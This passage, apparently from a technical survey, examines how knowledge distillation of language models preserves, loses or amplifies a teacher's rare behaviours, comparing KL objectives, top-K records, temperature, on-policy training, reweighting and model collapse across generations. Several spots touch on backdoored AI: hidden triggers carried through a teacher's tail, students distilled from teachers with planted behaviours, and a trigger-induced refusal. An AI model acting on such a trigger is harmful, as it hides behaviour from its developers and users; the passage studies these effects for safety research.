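Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Ghita and Desai used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the tail could not affect the answers directly. If the tail has a total probability of 8% in the student and 2% in the teacher, their greedy answers may still be identical. With ordinary sampling, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 80 tail tokens if the student wrote it and 20 if the teacher did. Ghita and Desai found that the top-15 students matched the teacher's full distribution less well, even though their scores held up. This is consistent with the results of Anshumann and colleagues, whose top-12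 student had a worse loss than the student without distillation but a better average task score.

The two studies also used different students and text. Anshumann and colleagues trained students from scratch on web pages, where many continuations are plausible. Ghita and Desai started with a trained model and used reasoning text, on which the teacher's 15 most likely tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions. Their test also had limited ability to show a benefit from the tail, because all the distilled students, including those trained on full probabilities, scored below the model they had started from.

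The best choice also depends on the teacher. Khanbayov and Kurban compared training on the teacher's top 1,024 tokens with training on its full probabilities for five pairs of models. Students trained on the shorter list predicted new text slightly better with two Qwen3 teachers, but clearly worse with a Gemma 3 teacher. The typical probability outside the list was about 0.05% for the Qwen3 teachers and 1.2% for Gemma 3, which may explain the difference, although five pairs are too few to be sure. Ghita and Desai's main results come from Qwen3, so they may not apply to teachers that give more probability to unlikely tokens.

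Ghita and Desai's own experiments include a case where the tail was essential. Reasoning models write a special token to end their reasoning and begin the answer. Early Qwen3 students often failed to write it, so Ghita and Desai added the tokens that open and close the reasoning to every stored list. They did not do this for a student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. When trained on the teacher's top 13 or 26 tokens, that student failed to end its reasoning and could not complete the test, but with the top 131 it scored within 0.4 points of the full-probability result. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) reports a related problem in on-policy distillation. The teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability, but the token that starts a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of prompts.

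A short list of tokens therefore seems good enough for a developer who wants high scores from a Qwen3-like teacher, provided the list includes the tokens that control the structure of the output. None of these studies measured a failure as rare as one in 10,000, so they are no evidence that a student trained on a short list will keep the teacher's rate of such failures.

### Matching the record to the access and the risk

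A developer who has the teacher's weights and is concerned about unlikely tokens should store hidden states. Random tokens are a good substitute when space is short and the aim is to match the teacher's distribution on average. Khanbayov and Kurban warn that a student trained on a fuller record also copies harmful behaviour in the tail more faithfully, which could include a hidden trigger.

For rare responses and rare prompts, the type of record matters less than which teacher outputs it includes. The storage figures below are approximate and assume a vocabulary of 100,000 to 150,000 tokens. The hidden-state figure uses Qwen3-8B as an example.

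| Record | Access needed | Bytes per position | Unlikely next token | Unlikely response to an ordinary prompt | Normal response to a rare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Outputs only | 3 | If sampled | If sampled | If the prompt is included |
| Text with the probability of each token | Outputs and their probabilities | 5 | If sampled, with its exact probability | If sampled, with the exact probability of that wording | If the prompt is included |
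| Top 100 tokens | The 100 highest probabilities | 600 | Only if it is in the top 100 | If sampled | If the prompt is included |
| About 12 random tokens | Full probabilities | 36 | Correct on average, but usually absent from a single reading | If sampled | If the prompt is included |
| Final hidden state | Weights | 8,192 | Always | If sampled | If the prompt is included |
| All logits | Full probabilities | 300,000 | Always | If sampled | If the prompt is included |

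## Choosing the training objective

A developer with a full record of the teacher's probabilities still has to choose how much each mismatch between student and teacher counts in training. Most common objectives give so little weight to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs that a student can stop producing it, or produce it ten times as often, with almost no change in the loss.

### The penalty for losing a rare failure

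Take a teacher that fails once in 10,000 outputs and a student that matches it in everything else. The divergence between them, in nats per output, depends on how often the student fails:

| Student's failure rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | infinite | 0.00010 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00036 | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.0014 |
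| 1 in 100 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |

In reverse KL, never failing costs almost nothing, and failing 100 times too often costs about 360 times as much.

Forward KL is infinite if the student gives zero probability to a failure that the teacher sometimes produces. But a developer who trains on sampled text computes the loss from a finite sample, and if that sample contains no failures, the infinite term never appears. A student that never fails then has the lowest loss, 0.0001 nats per output below that of a student with the teacher's true failure rate.

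The gradients differ as well. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how strongly each direction pushes on the logit of one token:

- Forward: P_S − P_T
- Reverse: P_S × ( ln(P_S / P_T) − KL )

Here P_S and P_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token, and KL is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose a single token determines whether the output fails, and the teacher gives that token a probability of one in 10,000 while the student gives it one in a million. Forward KL pushes the student towards the teacher's value about 20 times as strongly as reverse KL does. If the student's probability is one in 100 million, the forward push is about 1,000 times as strong, because the reverse push shrinks along with the student's probability.

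These amounts are tiny compared with ordinary training error. If the teacher chooses between two words with equal probability and the student splits them 51 to 49, that one choice adds 0.0002 nats to both the forward and the reverse KL. This is twice the reverse KL of a student that drops the failure completely, and a long answer contains hundreds of word choices. In *Don't Ignore the Tail*, Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026) measured the forward KL on new text for small students trained almost from scratch, and it stayed above about 0.4 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, that adds up to 200 nats or more.

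Random variation between batches also makes the failure harder to detect. A batch of 64 teacher outputs has a 99.4% chance of containing no failure, so nearly every training step slightly lowers the student's failure rate, and about one step in 157 raises it sharply. Even if two students differed only in their rate of this failure, one matching the teacher's rate and the other failing one time in a million, their average losses would differ by two standard errors only after about 65,000 teacher outputs.

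### A student that cannot fit every plan

A student too small to match the teacher exactly has to compromise, and the two directions of the KL favour different compromises.

Suppose a teacher writes programs that load data and then process it. It uses library A for both steps in 70% of programs and library B for both steps in the other 30%. Suppose also that the student is too small to take its first choice of library into account when it makes the second.

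With forward KL, this student does best by choosing A 70% of the time at each step. Then 49% of its programs use only A, 9% use only B, and 42% are broken mixtures that the teacher never produces. With reverse KL, any chance of writing a mixed program would make the divergence infinite, so the best student always uses A. All its programs work, but it never uses B, which the teacher uses in 30% of its programs.

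Real student models can keep track of which library they chose. They run out of capacity on subtler things, but the compromise is similar. Forward KL spreads probability over everything the teacher does and over the gaps between plans, while reverse KL concentrates it on plans the student can carry out well. Training with reverse KL can therefore easily lose a rare failure, and training with forward KL can produce new failures that the teacher doesn't have.

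Piskorz and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied the KL direction, the source of the text and the learning rate separately. Students trained with forward KL averaged 71% to 73% in every combination, while those trained with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On an arithmetic task, forward-KL students also solved more problems when allowed ten attempts per problem, even where the two groups did equally well on a single attempt, which suggests that they had kept a wider range of approaches.

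The researchers also told a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often its students did the same. Three of the four combinations of KL direction and text source produced students that answered almost entirely in Spanish. With the fourth, reverse KL on the student's own text, the student still answered mostly in English. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that once an answer had begun in English, the teacher still assigned a high probability to continuing in English, so training barely penalised the student for doing so. This combination failed to transfer even the teacher's normal behaviour, and a behaviour that the teacher shows once in 10,000 outputs would be even less likely to transfer.

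### Better samples, less coverage

A student model can look better when it covers less of the teacher's range of outputs. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* that this trade-off is the basic reason distillation improves text-generating models.

In one experiment, researchers trained a student on points in a plane that fell into eight clusters. The student could represent only a single Gaussian, and it centred that Gaussian on the empty space in the middle. The researchers then trained a teacher with four Gaussians, drew samples almost entirely from the one with the largest weight, and trained a new student on those samples. The new student fitted that region closely and missed the others. Both students minimised forward KL, so the new student's narrower fit came from the teacher's samples.

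Cha and Cho measure precision as the average log-probability that the true distribution assigns to the student's samples, and recall as the average log-probability that the student assigns to samples from that distribution. Distillation raised precision from −20.26 to −0.70 and lowered recall from −2.64 to −42.45.

A repeat of the experiment used language models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the true distribution, and a 360-million-parameter teacher learned from 10 million of its texts. Students with 135 million parameters then learned from text sampled from the teacher at different temperatures.

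| Text used to train the student | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's text, no distillation | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

Most of the change came from lowering the temperature. High precision is also an unreliable sign of quality, because repetitive text scores well if the larger model assigns it high probability.

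The recall figures confirm that coverage shrinks on average, but they can't show what happened to any one rare behaviour. If a student made a one-in-10,000 behaviour 100 times rarer, the student's recall would fall by less than 0.0005 nats per text, which is too small to show in this table.

### Temperature as a training choice

Sampling the teacher at a lower temperature changes the failure rate in the student's training data. Suppose again that one token decides whether an output fails, and that the teacher gives the failing token a probability of one in 10,000 and a single safe token the rest. The failure rate falls to one in 100,000 at a temperature of 0.8 and to one in 100 million at 0.5, and a student that imitates the sampled text perfectly will learn that lower rate.

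Lowering the temperature will remove rare failures that depend on an unlikely token, but it may not remove those that result from a series of ordinary choices. Two equally likely tokens stay equally likely at every temperature, so a failure that requires 20 such choices in a row is just as common at 0.5 as at 1.

Raising the temperature makes the unlikely token more likely. At a temperature of 2, the one-in-10,000 failure occurs about once in 100 attempts. But every other unlikely token becomes more common too, and the text soon becomes incoherent. When Sriraman and colleagues sampled a small Gemma 3 model at a temperature of 4, its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 60% to zero, and many answers turned into random characters.

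Hinton and colleagues' original method avoids this because the higher temperature flattens only the probabilities in the loss, so the text can stay ordinary. If the teacher gives the failing token one chance in 10,000 and the student gives it one in a million, the forward KL at that position is 0.00036 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.014 at a temperature of 2. A student that matches the teacher exactly at a temperature of 2 also matches it at 1, so the softened loss doesn't change the ideal result. However, a small student will use more of its limited capacity on unlikely tokens, most of which are harmless.

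### Giving the tail more weight

Dasgupta and colleagues increase the weight of unlikely tokens more selectively. Their method starts from the fact that the forward KL at one position splits exactly into two parts:

KL = KL_top + *a* · KL_tail

KL_top compares the two models on the teacher's K most probable tokens, with all the others combined into one extra category. KL_tail compares how the models distribute probability among those other tokens, after rescaling each model's probabilities for them to add up to 1. KL_tail is weighted by *a*, the teacher's total probability for those tokens. When the teacher is confident, *a* is small and KL_tail has little effect.

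Simply multiplying the second part by a constant made it hard to find a setting at which training converged. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore divide by the average of *a* over the text, written *ā*, which gives

KL_top + β · (*a* / *ā*) · KL_tail

to which they add the ordinary next-token loss on the training text. They usually set β to 2. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at a typical position, the weight on KL_tail rises from 0.05 to 2, a factor of 40. For the failing token in the earlier example, that would turn a penalty of 0.00036 nats into about 0.014, much the same boost as a softened loss at a temperature of 2. An exact match with the teacher still gives the lowest divergence.

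The researchers trained each student on about 2 billion tokens, which took up to a week on one graphics processor. The scores are averages over eight tasks, with K set to 10.

| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Tail-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B to 1.2B | 45.6 | not tested | 47.8 |
| Phi-2 2.8B to 1.1B | 49.1 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B to 1.2B | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
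| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 45.8 | 46.1 | 47.0 |

The tail-weighted loss needed about the same computation as forward KL, and students trained with it had a lower forward KL on new text than students trained on forward KL itself. Reverse KL gave the worst calibration over the whole vocabulary. For the Gemma student, its calibration error was 1.80, compared with 1.27 for forward KL and 1.17 for the tail-weighted loss. Scores peaked with K at 5 or 10. With larger values, the teacher's tail is nearly empty at many positions, and the extra weight goes mostly to the positions where the teacher is least certain.

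This is good evidence that ordinary forward KL makes too little use of the teacher's low-probability tokens, at least for small students trained briefly. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, which the researchers didn't measure. The modified loss gives a dangerous token and an unusual synonym the same extra weight, and it doesn't help the student learn a failure made of likely tokens.

### The on-policy training loop

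Thinking Machines describe on-policy distillation as the following loop:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the same answers in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
3. Each token gets a score of ln(P_T / P_S).
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
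5. The updated student answers the next batch.

A token's score is the natural log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.9. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher 60%, the score is +1.1. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is minus the reverse KL, so raising that average brings the student closer to the teacher. Each score covers only its own token. Thinking Machines tried also counting each token's effect on later tokens and saw no improvement.

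On-policy distillation takes relatively little compute because the teacher only scores text rather than writing it. Thinking Machines started with a student that had already learned from 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts with four answers each, raised the score to 70%. They estimate that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 2 million prompts in all and at least nine times as much compute, or about 30 times as much if the teacher's answers had to be generated first. The estimate extrapolates a trend, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

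Those 77,000 prompts produced about 308,000 answers. If the student fails in one answer out of 100 and the teacher in one out of 10,000, about 3,000 of those answers are failures. When a single token is responsible for a failure, that token gets a score of about −4.6, so the student should quickly learn to fail less. If the student instead fails once in a million answers, there is a 73% chance that the run contains no failures, leaving the teacher none to score. On-policy distillation is therefore good at reducing failures the student makes too often but poor at restoring ones it has lost. Thinking Machines make a similar point about skills. Reverse KL works only within what the student already produces, so they first train on teacher-written text, which can introduce new tokens.

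DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3 were trained with on-policy distillation, as was NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which combined it with reinforcement learning. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) cites the NVIDIA model and argues that training on student answers collected in advance often works better than generating fresh ones throughout.

Piskorz and colleagues also question the benefit of on-policy training. In their main tests, the best on-policy students averaged 72% and the best students trained on teacher text averaged 73%. The learning rate mattered far more for preserving a model's older skills than on-policy training, which people often credit with protecting them. Scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the training text.

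On-policy training, which uses text the student generates itself, raised students' scores by roughly 10 to 15 points on problems harder than those in training, although the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. On-policy training may also help with long answers. In a test where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL scored best, but the researchers ran each condition only once. Reverse KL generally did better on the student's own text than on the teacher's, so a developer who chooses it has more reason to use on-policy training.

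### How the student's tail can grow

An objective that compares only the teacher's top K tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, doesn't limit the total probability the student gives to all other tokens. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) shows that in on-policy training this total can grow until the student's text becomes useless.

The rescaled loss has no gradient on the logits outside the list, and its gradients on the listed logits add up to zero. Suppose the teacher gives token A 50%, token B 40% and everything else 10%, while the student gives A 10%, B 80% and everything else 10%. Training raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount until the ratio of their probabilities matches the teacher's. Because B started with most of the probability, lowering its logit removes more weight than raising A's adds. When the loss reaches zero,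 the student gives A 47%, B 38% and everything else 15%, compared with the teacher's 10% for everything else.

The effect can compound over many steps. As the student's tail grows, the student picks more tokens from outside the list, which lead to odd passages. The teacher's predictions are less certain in these passages, so its own tail is larger too and its scores are less useful.

Huang and Wei trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and K set to 16. The student's tail rose to about 60%, and the teacher's tail on the student's text rose to about 50%. In a run like this, accuracy on MATH-500 fell across checkpoints from above 70% to below 20% as the tail grew.

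Their repair is a tail bucket, one extra category for all the unlisted tokens, with no rescaling. The loss at each position becomes

Σ P_S(x) · ln( P_S(x) / P_T(x) ) + S_tail · ln( S_tail / T_tail )

where the sum runs over the K listed tokens, and S_tail and T_tail are the two models' total probabilities for the rest. A student with too large a tail now pays for it. In the same experiment both tails stayed close to zero. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, and includes the simpler method that scores only the token the student chose.

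| Student and teacher | Chosen token only | Rescaled top 16 | Top 16 with tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from OpenThinker3-7B | 37.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.6 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 |

The rescaled loss also hurt performance outside mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first student scored 23% with the rescaled loss and 76% with the repaired one. The problem was worst when the student was much weaker than the teacher, the list was short and the answers were long. It disappeared when student and teacher were close in ability. With the repaired loss, students trained on lists of only two tokens scored within half a point of those trained on lists of 32.

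Like any tail bucket, this one does not account for how the student divides the tail among tokens. Suppose both models give the tail 0.1% at some position, and the teacher gives a dangerous token in it one chance in a million. If the student puts its whole tail on that token, it will choose it 1,000 times as often as the teacher, and the loss can still be zero. Huang and Wei also describe a corrected version, which adds a term whenever the student chooses a token outside the list and on average equals the full reverse KL. The correction barely changed the scores, as expected with such small tails. It would eventually penalise the dangerous token, but the student would have to reach that position about 1,000 times to choose the token once.

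### When the teacher makes mistakes

So far, the developer's goal has been to match the teacher, but developers would often prefer to match a version of it without its mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues model this case with a teacher that, at each step, follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The developer has access only to this noisy teacher.

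For a clean teacher, the amount of text needed doesn't depend explicitly on its length. With noise, in the worst case, it grows in proportion to

(1 / (1 − η))^(L + 2)

for outputs of L tokens, even if the developer knows the noise rate and the noise distribution. At 500 tokens and an error rate of 0.1% per token, this multiplies the requirement by only 1.7. At 1% the factor is 155, and at 5% it is about 150 billion. An early error can take the teacher into a situation the clean policy would never reach, and the rest of the output may then contain no information about what the clean policy would have done. At 1% per token, only one 500-token output in about 150 is free of errors.

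On-policy feedback avoids the exponential growth. The teacher gives its opinion on the next token after each part of the student's text, so an error in one opinion doesn't affect the next. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds then grows at most with

L² · ln N / ( ε² · (1 − η)² )

where N is the number of candidate policies, as in the bound for clean teachers, and ε is the permitted error. They also prove that some cases require growth at least in proportion to L. When the noise is unknown, they have a guarantee only for a clean policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, with noise that is spread thinly and never outweighs the correct action. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on L at all.

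In the experiments, the successful versions of on-policy distillation had the student write greedily, always taking its most probable token, and then compared the two models' probabilities along that text. The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing down each running total. The noisy teacher drew a random digit 20% of the time and wrote only random digits after its first wrong total, so just 0.3% of its outputs were free of errors. Students that wrote greedily reached perfect accuracy, while students trained on the teacher's text, or on their own text sampled in the usual way, learned nothing. With a clean teacher, training on its text was the fastest method.

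The second task used the Gemma 3 teacher at a temperature of 4, at which it solved no problems. The greedy version with reverse KL still raised a smaller student above its starting score of 9%, while training on the teacher's text reduced the student's score to zero. The greedy version still worked because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the teacher's most probable token is still the right one to learn.

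These results are encouraging when a teacher's rare errors are unwanted, but the exponential penalty has little effect. A teacher that fails once in 10,000 outputs of 500 tokens has an error rate of about one in five million per token. At that rate, the formula raises the data requirement by about 0.01%. Nearly all of the teacher's text is clean, and the theorem gives a developer no reason to avoid training on it.

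Whether the failure is the teacher's most probable choice when it happens is more important. If the failure depends on an unlikely token, a student that always picks its most probable token (greedy decoding) will normally avoid it, even if training has copied the teacher's probabilities exactly. The failure can return if users sample from the same student at a temperature of 1. If the failure is instead a normal response to a rare prompt, such as a refusal that a trigger causes 99% of the time, the teacher's "noise" outweighs its correct behaviour on those prompts. The guarantee for unknown noise no longer applies, and both greedy decoding and reverse KL will favour the refusal whenever the trigger appears in training. The objective treats that refusal like anything else the teacher does reliably, so the developer has to address it by choosing suitable prompts and examples.

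## Adding rare cases to the training set

A developer can add examples of rare behaviour to the training data instead of waiting for them to turn up. The behaviour might be useful, such as the right response to an unusual emergency, or it might be a failure that a researcher wants to reproduce in a cheaper model. The added examples make the behaviour more common in the data than it is in the teacher, so the student may learn to produce it too often.

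### Ways to collect rare cases

The most efficient method is usually to choose prompts on which the behaviour is more common. Suppose the teacher is a coding model that fails on one in 100 requests in an uncommon programming language and never on other requests, and that 1% of requests use that language. An ordinary sample of 10,000 outputs contains one failure on average, but if half the prompts use the uncommon language, the sample contains about 50. The teacher still answers each prompt in its usual way, so a student that can tell the languages apart learns the right failure rate for each without any correction, but one that confuses them will fail too often on other requests.

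If the failure occurs at random on ordinary prompts, the developer has to sample many times and keep the failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, collecting 1,000 failures takes about 10 million outputs, which a grader has to check. A grader that wrongly flags one good output in 1,000 would flag about 10,000 good outputs along with the 1,000 failures. Keeping the failures also misrepresents how the teacher responds to those prompts, because it nearly always answers them correctly. But the sampling gives a good estimate of the true failure rate, because a count of 1,000 has a relative standard error of about 3%.

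Writing cases by hand requires no sampling from the teacher, and it may be the only option for a behaviour that nobody has seen the teacher produce. But the cases show only what the writer thinks the behaviour looks like, and they contain no information about how often the teacher produces it. If they share a style that the teacher's outputs lack, the student may learn to associate the behaviour with that style.

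### Correcting the frequency

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, but 1,000 of 10,000 training outputs show the behaviour, on the same kinds of prompt as the rest. Ordinary training then teaches the student a rate near 10%, a thousand times too high. To correct this, the developer can multiply each output's loss by a weight, the true share of its group divided by that group's share of the training set:

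- outputs that show the behaviour: 0.0001 / 0.10 = 0.001
- all other outputs: 0.9999 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11

Importance sampling weights the training examples so that the 1,000 rare cases count as one output in total and the other 9,000 count as 9,999, which restores the true proportion of one in 10,000.

A weighted set is better than an ordinary sample of the same size, which has a 37% chance of containing no rare cases. About 99.9% of batches of 64 outputs from the weighted set contain at least one, so the student's rate of rare behaviour changes smoothly instead of jumping whenever a case appears. But all 1,000 cases together affect the loss only as much as one ordinary output, so using capacity on them still does little to lower a small student's loss.

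The weights can also fail when the student is large. If each prompt appears only once and the student can memorise every answer, it can reach the lowest loss on every prompt at the same time. A weight of 0.001 then makes the student learn the rare cases more slowly but doesn't change the final result.

Choosing the weights also requires knowing the teacher's true rate. If the developer assumes one in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 50,000, even perfect weighted training teaches the student to show the behaviour five times too often. Enriched data is therefore best for teaching a student what a behaviour looks like, while the developer measures its rate separately in both models.

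*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes language-model experiments that worked this way. The researchers distilled students from teachers with planted behaviours, using prompts likely to bring those behaviours out. They kept every answer, whether or not it showed the behaviour, and trained some students on an equal number of answers to general prompts as well. They then measured the behaviour on separate prompts and picked a version of each student whose rate was within one standard error of its teacher's and below 1.5% on control prompts. The behaviours were common enough on the chosen prompts to make these checks practical, which they wouldn't be for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

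### Experiments with under-represented classes

Most experiments on rare cases in distillation use image classifiers, where a rare class is one with few training images. In *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, Kim (2025) made standard image collections uneven, so that the largest class had up to 100 times as many images as the smallest. In the most uneven version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the smallest class made up about one image in 2,000. The test sets had the same number of images for each class.

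Ordinary distillation sometimes lowered accuracy on rare classes while raising the average. On the most imbalanced version of another dataset, TinyImageNet, one student's accuracy on the rarest third of classes fell from 4.7% without a teacher to 3.4% with distillation, while its overall accuracy rose from 30.6% to 31.4%. Accuracy on rare classes fell for three of the four pairs of models at that level of imbalance.

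Kim's remedy sorts the classes into common, medium and rare groups. It scales the teacher's probabilities to give each group about the same total over a batch, then gives equal weight to the mismatches within each group. On the most uneven CIFAR-100 test, one student trained this way reached 27.2% accuracy on rare classes, compared with 15.1% for the best competing method and 15.3% for the teacher. The two changes worked much better together than apart. In a less uneven test, accuracy on rare classes was 36.8% with ordinary distillation, 40.5% with scaling alone, 42.3% with equal weights alone, and 49.7% with both.

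A student that beats its teacher on rare classes has not copied the teacher's probabilities. Kim's method treats rare classes as if they were as common as the others, which suits a balanced test. But it would be a poor way to copy the rate of a rare failure, because it would make the failure far too common.

Distillation can favour some classes even when every class has the same number of training images. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Respecting Transfer Gap in Knowledge Distillation*, ranked the classes in CIFAR-100, a balanced dataset, by how much probability the teacher gave them. Distillation improved recall, the share of a class's images that the student recognises, by 5.1 points for the top 25 classes but only 0.9 for the bottom 25. To counter this, they gave more weight to images on which the distilled student did worse than a second classifier trained only on the correct labels.

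*Knowledge Distillation Dealing with Sample-wise Long-tail Problem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looks for unusual images instead of rare classes, and gives more weight to images whose internal representations in the teacher are unlike those of the rest of the batch. Accuracy rose by about 1.2 points on the most unusual quarter of images and by less than 0.1 on the most typical quarter. A similar method might find unusual prompts without anyone describing them first. It would be less useful for rare responses to ordinary prompts, because those prompts would not stand out from the rest.

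There is less evidence for language models. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 284 records of the teacher's work and 498 of the student's. The student used every type of action found in the teacher's records, but its choices were more concentrated, with 0.41 bits less entropy. It had therefore kept the less common actions, though it probably used them less often than the teacher did. The comparison is too small to show whether the student also kept very rare actions, because an action the teacher takes in one session out of 1,000 has a 75% chance of not appearing in 284 records.

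### Losing rare behaviour over several generations

If a developer distils a student from another student, there is another chance that sampling will miss the rare behaviour. Suppose each generation learns from 10,000 outputs of the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. For a behaviour with a rate of one in 10,000, the number of cases in the first dataset approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. If that dataset has three cases, the next will have three on average. If it has none, no later generation will show the behaviour.

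This is a branching process, like a family in which each person has one child on average. If q₍ₖ₎ is the chance that the behaviour has disappeared by generation *k*, then

q₍₁₎ = e⁻¹ = 36.8%, and q₍ₖ₊₁₎ = exp(q₍ₖ₎ − 1)

The second formula holds because every line that starts with a case in the first dataset has to die out within the next *k* generations. The chance of loss falls quickly as the datasets get larger:

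| Generations | Chance of loss with 10,000 outputs each | Chance of loss with 100,000 outputs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved the general form of this result in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. They found that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. By the same formula, if the first dataset is expected to contain one case, the chance of loss passes 50% after two generations. With ten expected cases it takes 27 generations, and with 100 it takes nearly 300.

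The average rate over many such chains doesn't fall, because increases in some chains offset losses in others. The behaviour survives five generations in 27% of chains, and in those it is on average 3.7 times as common as in the teacher. Repeated distillation can therefore amplify a rare failure as well as remove it. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies ways both can happen when models that fill in several tokens at once train repeatedly on their own output.

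A behaviour can also become much rarer without disappearing. With 100,000 outputs per generation, it has a 4.4% chance of disappearing within five generations, but a 24% chance of ending up at less than half its original rate. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes forecasting falls below a chosen fraction of the original rate, while allowing for later recovery.

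Selecting outputs between generations can make rare cases disappear much faster. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies selection that favours outputs resembling a reference dataset. If the reference lacks some rare cases, as one hospital's records might, the selection removes those cases from the generated data too. In the example with 10,000 outputs, discarding half of the rare cases in each generation raises the chance of loss after five generations from 73% to 98%.

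Real students don't reproduce frequencies exactly, so they can lose behaviour in a different pattern. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of language models. The trait weakened sharply in the first student. After that, each student kept on average 86% of the previous one's level up to generation five, and 93% from then on. The study covers only three selected chains and can't show whether the trait would disappear or level off.

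### Model collapse and the value of original data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this kind of decline model collapse. In their account, models first lose rare events and later produce a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles the original data. They trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

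Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also made errors that the original model would never have made. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly, but those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. They also generated text with beam search, which probably removes rare behaviour faster than sampling does.

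Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep all the earlier data. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each generation write a new set. Prediction error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the originals. Models trained on a growing set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so a larger dataset alone did not prevent the decline.

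A model can still lose details that its average error doesn't reflect. In the same study, image models whose training sets kept all earlier data continued to generate faces of both men and women but no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

In the branching example, keeping the teacher's original 10,000 outputs in every training set holds the chance of loss at 37%, because a case in the original data can never drop out. The behaviour can still become rarer, since by the fifth generation a single original case might be the only one among 50,000 outputs. Keeping a random tenth of the original outputs protects the behaviour less, because each generation's training set would have only a 10% chance of including that case.

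Researchers disagree about how well original data prevents collapse in general. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that in simple regression models, generated data stops doing harm only if its share of the training set shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid collapse even as the share of original data shrinks towards zero, if all earlier data is kept and certain standard assumptions hold. It also gives artificial examples in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

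The disagreement comes partly from different uses of the word "collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions. Some researchers use it for any lasting increase in error, others only for error that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average error to stay under control in large-scale pretraining, but expect models to lose some rare data, at a rate nobody yet knows.

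A developer who still has the teacher can avoid this compounding by distilling every student directly from it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model trained entirely on generated data need not collapse if the data comes from a stable source. A teacher that doesn't change is a stable source. Each student then has the same 37% chance of missing the behaviour, no matter how many students came before it. If the teacher won't stay available, the developer can save its rare cases and an estimate of how often they occur, then add the cases to each later dataset with the appropriate weights.

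## Checking which hidden traits reached the student

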